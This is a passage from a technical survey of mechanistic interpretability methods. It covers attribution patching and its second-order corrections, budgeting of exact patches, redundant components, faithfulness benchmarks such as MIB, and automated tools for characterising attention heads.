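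Finally, the researcher must choose a cutoff. This is a threshold in ACDC, $k$ in EAP and the circuit size in PEAP, and there is no general rule for setting it. Syed and colleagues reported results for every value of $k$, which makes for a fair comparison but does not determine which components to intervene on. Zou and colleagues tried sets of up to 64 heads and chose 32, the smallest size at which the learned masks clearly beat random heads in both directions and in all three models. In Qwen, however, the effect of the first mask was still growing beyond that point.

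## Checking the scores and the circuit they select

A search can go wrong even when the metric, the counterfactual prompts and the cutoff are sensible. A gradient estimate can be far from the effect it approximates, and components that score well individually may not reproduce the behaviour together. The usual test of a finished circuit is also prone to error.

### Where a gradient estimate goes wrong

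Suppose a network's output is $\tanh(a)$, where $a$ is a single activation. The function is an S-shaped curve that flattens near 1 for large positive $a$ and near −1 for large negative $a$. If patching moves $a$ from 3 to −3, the output falls by 1.99, almost its entire range. But the slope at $a = 3$ is only about 0.0099. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in $a$, −6, and estimates that the output changes by about −0.06. The estimate has the right sign but is more than thirty times too small, so a component with a decisive effect would rank near the bottom.

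The gap between estimate and truth has a standard expansion:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change that patching makes to the activation. The first term on the right is the attribution-patching estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation.

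*When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026) finds that most of this curvature comes from the layers downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component itself (for example, a neuron's activation function). In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

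Earlier fixes changed the backward pass. AtP\*, from 2024, targets specific known failures, such as effects that cancel each other in the gradient. Relevance patching, from 2025, replaces the gradients with coefficients from different propagation rules. In the small model Pythia-410M, AtP\* cut the error from 4.4% to 2.9% on attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% on MLP neurons, measured before their activation function. AtP\* has no official code, so the researchers rebuilt it from its published description for this comparison.

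### Adding the second-order term

Their own method adds the second term of the expansion to the estimate. Writing out $H$ in full would be impractical, but the formula uses only $H\delta$, which a second backward pass can compute directly. The procedure takes a little under three times as long as plain attribution patching. In the same comparison on Pythia-410M, it reduced the error to 1.0% for heads and 11.7% for neurons.

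In the tanh example, the second-order term is −0.35, which moves the estimate from −0.06 to −0.41. This is still far from the true value of −1.99 because the change is too large for a single expansion. To fix this, the method splits the change into $K$ equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature at each one. Two steps give −3.12, which overshoots, and six give −2.00. In general, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

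The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
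| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, so the tanh problem also occurs in a real network. On factual completion, even five steps left most of the error. Those prompts replaced one token with a random one, a cruder change than swapping names. With more natural pairs, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the one-step correction cut the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

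The researchers also define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. They suggest treating scores above 0.3 as a warning. In the tanh example, the score is 0.35 / 0.06, or about 6. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. A high score is a reason to check a component rather than discard it.

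The paper recommends screening every component with attribution patching, then correcting only those with high reliability scores. But the score already contains the second-order term, so anyone who has computed it for every component can apply the one-step correction everywhere without extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding where to use the five-step correction or an exact patch.

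Better estimates do not necessarily change the ranking much. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation with exact patching was 0.568 before the one-step correction and 0.567 after it. The gains came near the cutoff, where a small shift decides whether a head gets into the circuit. Head 4.11 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. (The paper calls 4.11 a duplicate-token head, whereas Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head.)

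### Spending a budget of exact patches

Researchers usually rank components by their estimates, then patch them exactly, starting from the top, until the budget runs out.

How far down the list one has to go depends heavily on the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) counted the exact patches needed to reduce the summed error to 1% of the summed effects in single MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, which have 14,336 neurons each. Subject–verb agreement needed 32 patches per layer, IOI needed 2,416 and factual completion needed 5,664.

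This practice can miss relevant components. A shortlist of the top 20 heads in GPT-2 small would have left out head 4.11, and nobody could have detected the omission from the exact results for those 20. The only way to find such omissions is to patch some low-ranked components as well.

Zhang and colleagues do this, and use what they learn to correct components they never patch. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. It works in four steps:

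1. Sort the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch a small sample from every group exactly and record the error of each estimate.
3. Take the median of those errors and add it to the estimate of every component that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the largest estimates.

Suppose the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. Their median is 0.03, so the estimate for an unpatched component moves from 0.10 to 0.13. Their mean is 0.124 because of the one outlier, and using it would have made most of the other estimates less accurate. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that the team tested.

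The sample has to include ordinary components. When the team took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the results got worse in eight of the nine combinations. With a representative sample and 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP had 11% to 26% less error than patching only the top of the list for the same running time. The models were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and the method took one to seven seconds per layer.

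These gains matter less for choosing an intervention target than you might expect from the percentages. On Gemma-2-9B, both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Guided-AP mainly improves the many small scores, which helps when adding up effects or comparing whole layers.

A second version uses measurements from earlier prompts. If attribution patching makes a similar error for a head on each prompt, the program can estimate that error from a few measured prompts and subtract it from the head's average score over thousands of others. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the program had measured heads mostly on prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors on those prompts were not typical. Where the correction helped,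 the team projected that it would save more computation than it used after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### What single-component scores miss

Exact patching removes the estimate's error, but it still scores one component at a time. For example, a network might have two components, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Its output is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

| | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
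|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so both score zero, but removing both destroys the behaviour. The interaction effect is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the two separate effects, which here is −1 − (0 + 0) = −1. When both components are needed, each separate removal has an effect of −1, so the interaction is −1 − (−1 − 1) = +1. An interaction of zero would mean that the separate scores add up to the effect of removing both.

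Better gradients do not help here. We can write the first row as $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is removed. At $a = b = 1$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b = 0$, and the second derivative with respect to $a$ alone is also zero. Attribution patching, the second-order correction and exact patching therefore all give a score of zero. The missing information is in the mixed derivative, which describes how the effect of A changes with B. *When Attribution Patching Lies* notes that computing these mixed terms means working through pairs of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but one MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B has about 103 million pairs of neurons.

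Denoising solves this simple case, because restoring either component brings the right answer back. But suppose the right answer requires a third component, C, together with either A or B. Removing A from the intact network doesn't change the answer, because B can replace it. Restoring only A in the corrupted network doesn't change the answer either, because C is still missing. The same is true of B, so A and B both score zero in both directions, and a search would keep only C.

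They can be found by scoring the components again after removing some of the others. Once A is removed, B becomes essential and its score jumps. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way, by removing the name movers first. A program can do this by removing the highest-scoring components, repeating the search, and looking for scores that have risen. In the A, B and C example, however, removing C would break the behaviour. The program would have to remove components in small groups, or learn a mask over the whole set as Zou and colleagues did.

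This kind of redundancy also occurs in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways produced the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text.

### Faithfulness and the MIB benchmark

The standard test of a selected circuit is its faithfulness, which researchers often put on a common scale:

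$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)}$$

$M(G)$ is the metric for the full network, $M(C)$ is the metric when only the circuit is intact, and $M(\varnothing)$ is the metric when nothing is intact. If these are 3.5, 2.7 and −0.5, the faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. Instead of this scale, other researchers use the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full network's.

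Faithfulness usually rises with the size of the circuit, so a comparison at one size can favour the wrong method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, measures faithfulness at a range of sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and CMD is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, where lower is better. If a circuit's faithfulness is 0.8 at one size and 1.2 at another, averaging over the two gives a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0.2.

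Values above 1 mean that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. CPR rewards such values and CMD penalises them, so CPR is better for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD is better for finding a circuit that reproduces what the network does.

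In the 2025 comparison, EAP-IG had the best average performance, and other gradient methods were competitive. *When Attribution Patching Lies* later ran the benchmark in six settings, using scores from its five-step correction. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
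| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

The corrected scores did better than both older methods on both measures in five of the six settings. In the sixth, IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG had the highest CPR and plain EAP had the lowest CMD.

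Rankings also change with the task and the type of circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task, using circuits of equal size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. The EAP-IG circuits were made of the highest-scoring connections, which can include pieces that do not connect to each other. How a circuit is built from the scores can matter as much as the scores. The PEAP algorithm builds its circuit by adding only connections that lead into the existing one.

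### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

All of these comparisons assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They were concerned that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so the circuit computes under conditions that never occur in the intact network. They call this context distortion. A circuit might get a high score because it happens to work well with the replacement values.

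They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage. Each circuit got a faithfulness score and a score called $Q$. Faithfulness was computed on 100 prompts from the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full network's. $Q$ was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit's top answer matched the full network's. For the later-year task, called Greater-Than, $Q$ was the share of correct answers. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher $Q$ has the lower faithfulness.

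The first experiment involved no search. The team took known circuits for 14 tasks, four from published work on pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench, whose small transformers have circuits known in advance. They then replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each circuit with others from outside it. When replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the others. Using zeros as replacement values made the error rate much higher in some cases. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, it rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, about the same as choosing at random. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a $Q$ that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

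The second experiment used circuits found by search methods. The team ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns a mask over connections) 30 times each per task, with different random seeds. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks, for each kind of replacement value.

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
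| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |

Changing the metric had little effect. With values from other prompts, the overall rate was 18.0% for the divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probability.

Most of the misrankings counted in the first column made little difference. The median loss among these pairs was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 pairs lost 5 points or more. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. EAP-IG had the highest rate, apparently in part because its circuits were so similar. Their average $Q$ was 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, which left little for any score to rank.

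A more basic objection is that if replacement distorts faithfulness, it can distort $Q$ too, because Geng and colleagues compute $Q$ by running the circuit with the values outside it replaced by values from other prompts. In the first column of the table, both scores use the same kind of replacement, so the disagreements there may only show that matching probabilities and matching top answers are different goals. In the other columns, the disagreement shows that the two kinds of replacement favour different circuits, but not which kind is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$ measures behaviour and that a circuit can match the network's answers without containing its mechanism.

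The InterpBench results partly answer this objection, because the right circuit in those tasks is known independently of $Q$. In one task, the known circuit had a $Q$ of 99.9%, while circuits with 75% of its connections swapped for others averaged 10.8%. Nevertheless, when zeros were used as the replacement values, the altered circuit scored better on faithfulness in all 30 comparisons. With averages or values from other prompts, the known circuit scored better every time. This is strong evidence against using zeros to choose between circuits, at least without also checking another kind of replacement.

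To test whether distorted surroundings cause the misrankings, the team selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment in which the $Q$ gap was at least half a point and the misranking persisted on the test prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact network, leaving both circuits unchanged. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on the test prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

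This shows that the ranking can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistake, because the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and success meant reversing a choice between two options. The team did not run matched random controls or apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs. If restoring signals reversed correct rankings about as often, the 96 cases would only show that rankings of similar circuits are easy to reverse.

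### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A search can return a different circuit when the prompt template changes, as noted earlier. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the prompt's tokens were in the training data. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should predict "D". The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they did three runs in each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, which produced 75 circuits in total.

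The circuits had different connections in different bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't establish that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens, because connections found only in one band also helped on the others. A core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that did the same job.

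The researchers call this phantom specialisation and attribute it to redundancy. When two connections can substitute for each other, ACDC keeps one, and small differences in the data determine which. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement had the same result. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules used different components, and could tell them apart with the same procedure. The main result does not rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component, because the circuits did not distinguish positions or features.

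A component missing from one circuit may therefore still work as an intervention target, but one that appears in most runs is a safer choice. The researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

They also found a large difference between two ways of testing a circuit. One keeps only the connections the search selected. The other, which is common in published work, keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If the search chose two of a head's 200 outgoing connections, the second test keeps all 200. Keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

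The stricter test is not always fairer, though. InterpBench defines its circuits by components, so Geng and colleagues had to expand the 30 connections listed for one circuit to 587 before the set reproduced the known circuit's output. A test should use the same units as the claim, so if the claim is about particular connections, the test should keep only those.

### Checks for an automated pipeline

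*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library released in July 2026 that can run several such tests together. It offers 13 search methods, six of which its developers have tested across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. After a search, a single command runs six checks that cover whether the circuit is faithful, stable and robust. Seth and colleagues chose several checks over a single score because earlier work had shown that changing the replacement values can reverse the ranking of search methods. The library also provides matched baselines for comparison and can build counterfactual prompts from a user's own data.

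A panel of checks only helps if the pipeline has a rule for what to do when they disagree, because a program won't notice an odd result and investigate it as a researcher would. The checks below follow from the failures above and are listed roughly in the order a pipeline could run them. Only the last needs a known answer, and it has to run just once per version because it tests the pipeline itself.

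| Check | Sign of failure | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the second-order term for each estimate | It is more than about 0.3 times the estimate | The gradient is unreliable there, so patch the component exactly |
| Patch a random sample of low-ranked components exactly | Some have large effects | The shortlist has missed components |
| Patch in both directions | A component matters in only one | Another component can replace it, or it depends on one that is missing |
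| Remove the top components and score the rest again | Scores near zero rise sharply | Backup components exist |
| Test the circuit on new prompts, keeping only the selected connections | Faithfulness falls well below its earlier value | The circuit fits the search prompts, or the first test kept extra connections |
| Compare with random circuits of the same size | They score about as well | The test cannot tell circuits apart |
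| Repeat the test with other replacement values | The preferred circuit changes | The score depends on the replacement, so report both circuits |
| Repeat the search with other prompts and seeds, and test each circuit on every set | The circuits differ but all work everywhere | Several circuits can do the job, so keep the shared core |
| Run the whole pipeline on a model with a known circuit | It prefers an altered circuit to the known one | The pipeline's scoring or settings are wrong |

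## Reading attention patterns automatically

Once a search has scored a model's components, researchers have to find out what the high-scoring ones do. For an attention head, they usually start with its attention pattern, which shows which earlier tokens the head reads from. Programs can now measure, sort and describe these patterns for every head in a model. But a pattern is a poor guide to what the head outputs or whether the model depends on the head.

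### From a picture to a number

Researchers usually draw an attention pattern as an image, with a row for each token position, a column for each position it can attend to, and stronger colours for larger weights. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a line just below the main diagonal, and a head that always attends to one particular token produces a vertical stripe.

To turn such a rule into a score, a program averages the weights in the cells where the rule predicts attention. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, the previous-token score is

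$$P = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,i-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$. (Even this simple label can be disputed, as with one head in a Pythia model discussed later.)

Induction heads read from the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, so the test text has to repeat. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, take 1,000 common tokens, repeat them in the same order, and compute

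$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} a_{N+j,\;j+1}$$

where $N$ is the length of the first copy. For the sequence A B C D A B C D, $N$ is 4 and $j$ runs from 1 to 3, so the sum covers positions 5, 6 and 7. When $j$ is 1, the formula looks up the attention from position 4 + 1 = 5, the second A, to position 1 + 1 = 2, the first B. Position 6 should read from the first C, and position 7 from the first D. If these three weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the induction score is 0.6. The formula leaves out the final D because the token after the first D already belongs to the second copy.

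A perfect induction head scores 1. When a sequence of 1,000 tokens is repeated, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores less than 0.001. There is no agreed cutoff between these scores, and the score also depends on the test text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) measured three small transformers that read one character at a time, trained on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters. When test characters were drawn uniformly at random, no head in the English or Japanese model reached the paper's threshold of 0.3. When they were drawn at their frequencies in the training text, each model had exactly one induction head, and the English one scored 0.57.

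High scores do predict importance on tasks that closely resemble the test. Bajaj and colleagues showed models 500 random words, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability they gave to the word that had followed it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.42% with only the top-scoring head removed and 0.02% with the top 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads from outside the top 300 raised the probability in seven of the eight models tested, all but the base version of Gemma-2-9B.

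### Separating distance from content

A head may read from a token because it is nearby or because of what it contains. Positional kernels separate the two. They split the key at position $i$ into a part that depends only on position, $P_i$, and a remainder that depends on content, $E_i$. Because the softmax exponentiates its inputs, the sum becomes a product:

$$e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}} = e^{q \cdot P_i/\sqrt{d}} \; e^{q \cdot E_i/\sqrt{d}}$$

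The positional kernel is the first factor, rescaled to sum to one over all positions. It is the attention pattern the head would have if content made no difference. To estimate $P_i$, a program can average the head's keys at each position over about 500 text samples. The content should average to roughly the same vector at every position, and adding the same amount to every position's score doesn't change the softmax output.

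Suppose a head's kernel is 0.6 for the nearest token, 0.3 for the next and 0.1 for the third, and the tokens' content factors are 1, 1 and 6. The products are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, which normalize to attention weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first and third tokens look equally important in the pattern, but the head attends to the first because it is near and to the third because of its content.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds three kinds of kernel in the first layer of GPT-2 small: local ones that focus on the last few tokens, ones that decay slowly with distance, and nearly uniform ones. The kind of kernel can distinguish heads that share a label. Heads 0.1, 0.10 and 0.5 all attend to earlier copies of the current token, but 0.1 and 0.10 favour nearby copies, while 0.5 attends about equally to copies at any distance. The quantity $1/\sum_i \text{pos}_i^2$,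 where $\text{pos}_i$ is the kernel's value at position $i$, summarises a kernel's spread. It equals $m$ for a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens, and about 2.2 for the kernel in the example.

The split works best in the first layer. Deeper layers may represent other kinds of position, such as which sentence a token is in, and the average key no longer captures these. Many newer models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, so their kernels depend on the key as well.

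A different test is to shuffle the earlier tokens. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) calls a head positional if it keeps attending to the same positions after the shuffle, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens to their new positions. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves that a head can come close to doing both only if its attention is nearly uniform.

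### HeadVis

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that researchers at Anthropic built for browsing attention heads across ordinary text. The tool plots each head as a point, and the user chooses whether the axes and colours represent the layer, the head's index, or one of several computed metrics. One metric is an induction score measured on ordinary text instead of random tokens. Heads at the extreme of a metric are often the interpretable ones, so the plot helps the user choose which heads to examine first.

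For a chosen attention head, the tool shows the texts with the strongest attention and the tokens that most often attend to others or are attended to. It can also break down the attention between two tokens into pairs of features, one at each token. The team used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model, and released a version with precomputed results for Gemma 3 1B.

The features showed that one head with a high induction score was matching the vowel sound at the ends of lines. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score does not measure this matching because it counts only repeats of the same token.

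Earlier work had identified another head that measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that this head also joins the pieces of long words and of years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". The program projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they varied most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Neither the patterns nor the features revealed the exact rule for years, however. When the team substituted one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

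A third head attended between places and people in a pattern that was hard to explain at first. The researchers noticed that it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. They guessed that the head picks out items that do not belong. To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit the rule, so it probably describes only part of what the head does.

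HeadVis automates measurement and display, but a person still has to pick a head, guess its rule, write sentences that could disprove the guess, and decide when the explanation is good enough. Luger and colleagues looked at one pair of tokens at a time, so they could have missed rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as "read from A if there is one, otherwise from B".

### Mining patterns at scale

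Browsing attention patterns by hand is impractical when there are millions of them. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) treats each pattern as a greyscale image and sorts the images automatically. It studies StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on real Java files cut to 256 tokens.

First, they trained an image model to reconstruct 256 × 256 attention patterns with half of their patches hidden. Training only worked after they took the logarithm of the attention weights, because the few tokens that receive most of the attention would otherwise have dominated it. The trained model turns any pattern into a list of 512 numbers. Separately for each head, they compressed each list to eight numbers and grouped similar lists into clusters. This gave up to 1,920 clusterings per model, each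 of about 110,000 patterns.

The team then tested whether the clusters could predict the model's mistakes. For each of ten code-completion tasks, a classifier used only the cluster label of each head's pattern to predict whether the model's next token was right. The model was right on half of the examples, so chance accuracy was 50%. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% and was highest on the task of predicting the end of a line.

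To find which heads influenced these guesses, the researchers used SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs. A head's share is the average change in the prediction when its label is added to various sets of other heads' labels. The researchers picked the heads most associated with right answers, those most associated with wrong answers, and those with almost no influence. They then set the outputs of up to 800 heads to zero and ran the model on 1,000 examples it had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

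Removing a few of the influential heads helped. On line endings, the 15-billion-parameter model gained 271 correct answers overall, or 13.6% of the 2,000 examples. Half of these examples were errors by design, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary code, where there may be fewer errors to fix. Removing more heads eventually made every originally right answer wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after between 100 and 400 removals, depending on the task and the group of heads removed. Removing random heads or heads with little influence caused a more gradual decline.

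SHAP values could therefore be used to find heads that matter, but not to tell whether a head helps or hurts. Removing a few of the heads associated with right answers could help, as removing those associated with wrong answers did. This makes sense because the values explain the classifier, which is given only the attention patterns, rather than the code model itself. Katzy and colleagues suggest using the method to choose heads for closer study.

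Clusters come without descriptions, but a language model can write them as code. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of a head's attention and asked for a Python function that would predict the pattern from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real pattern. To calculate this, they added up the smaller of the real and predicted weights in each cell, then divided by the sum of the larger ones. If the real weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the function predicts 1, 0 and 0, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%.

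The team used Claude to write one program for each of 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total. The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in Llama-3.2-3B, although the paper's appendix gives only 61% for GPT-2. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. A plausible description of a head's examples is therefore often not the best one available for that head, so it is worth testing every description on every head.

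### What a head writes

All of these methods look at where a head reads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, look at what it writes, without running the model at all. Their method, MAPS, multiplies three sets of weights:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Here $E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $U$ turns vectors into logits. The entry of $M$ in row "France" and column "Paris" estimates how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France".

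To test for a known relation, such as country to capital, the program takes a list of pairs and counts how often the second word is among the row's highest entries, usually the top 10 or 25. If the capital is there for 30 of 100 countries, the head scores 30%. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%. Removing the same number of other heads left that accuracy at 95%, and accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

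MAPS can also look for relations that nobody has listed. It finds the 30 tokens that the head's weights amplify most, takes the top five outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including heads that turn a period of time into a longer one, such as "day" into "month". Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time on whether there was a pattern. The method can miss operations that do not map one token to another, and it finds fewer patterns in early layers. It also leaves out the queries and keys, so it cannot show when a head will read from "France".

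Newer language models can analyse the queries and keys too. In November 2026, Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of the three character-level transformers, without their embeddings. Claude could do calculations on the weights in a Python session but could not run the networks. It named the true induction head in all 15 runs, often along with a few weaker ones. The strongest previous-token head in the Python model was in the third layer, and Claude never found it because it had decided that such heads must be in the first. Kundu was replicating work by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra had listed exactly the right copying heads in three similar networks.

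Reading and writing both matter when a model has to draw a conclusion from a text. Suppose a story mentions that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. A useful head may read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". Earlier detectors looked for heads that read the same token the model then produces, so they would miss this one. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score, LOCOS, that measures the push a head gives to the right answer from each position $j$:

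$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is the head's output if it attended only to $j$, and $u$ is the direction that raises the answer's logit. In the paper's illustration, head A gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its score is about zero. Head B gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of only 0.08 but scores 1.3. The full method sums $\phi_j$ over the relevant passage and subtracts the contribution of an average passage of the same length. The subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's logit regardless of the passage.

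On Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the answers' overlap with the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000, while removing 50 heads chosen by the best earlier detector reduced it to 0.292. Only about half of this gain came from using the heads' outputs. A version of LOCOS that made the same comparison between passages using only attention weights reduced the overlap to 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, removing the heads chosen by the attention-only version did more damage than removing those chosen by LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the output mainly makes the score more reliable across models. They also found that only two or three of the top ten LOCOS heads were among the top ten from activation patching, so a high LOCOS score does not show that a head matters on its own.

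### When a clear pattern does not matter

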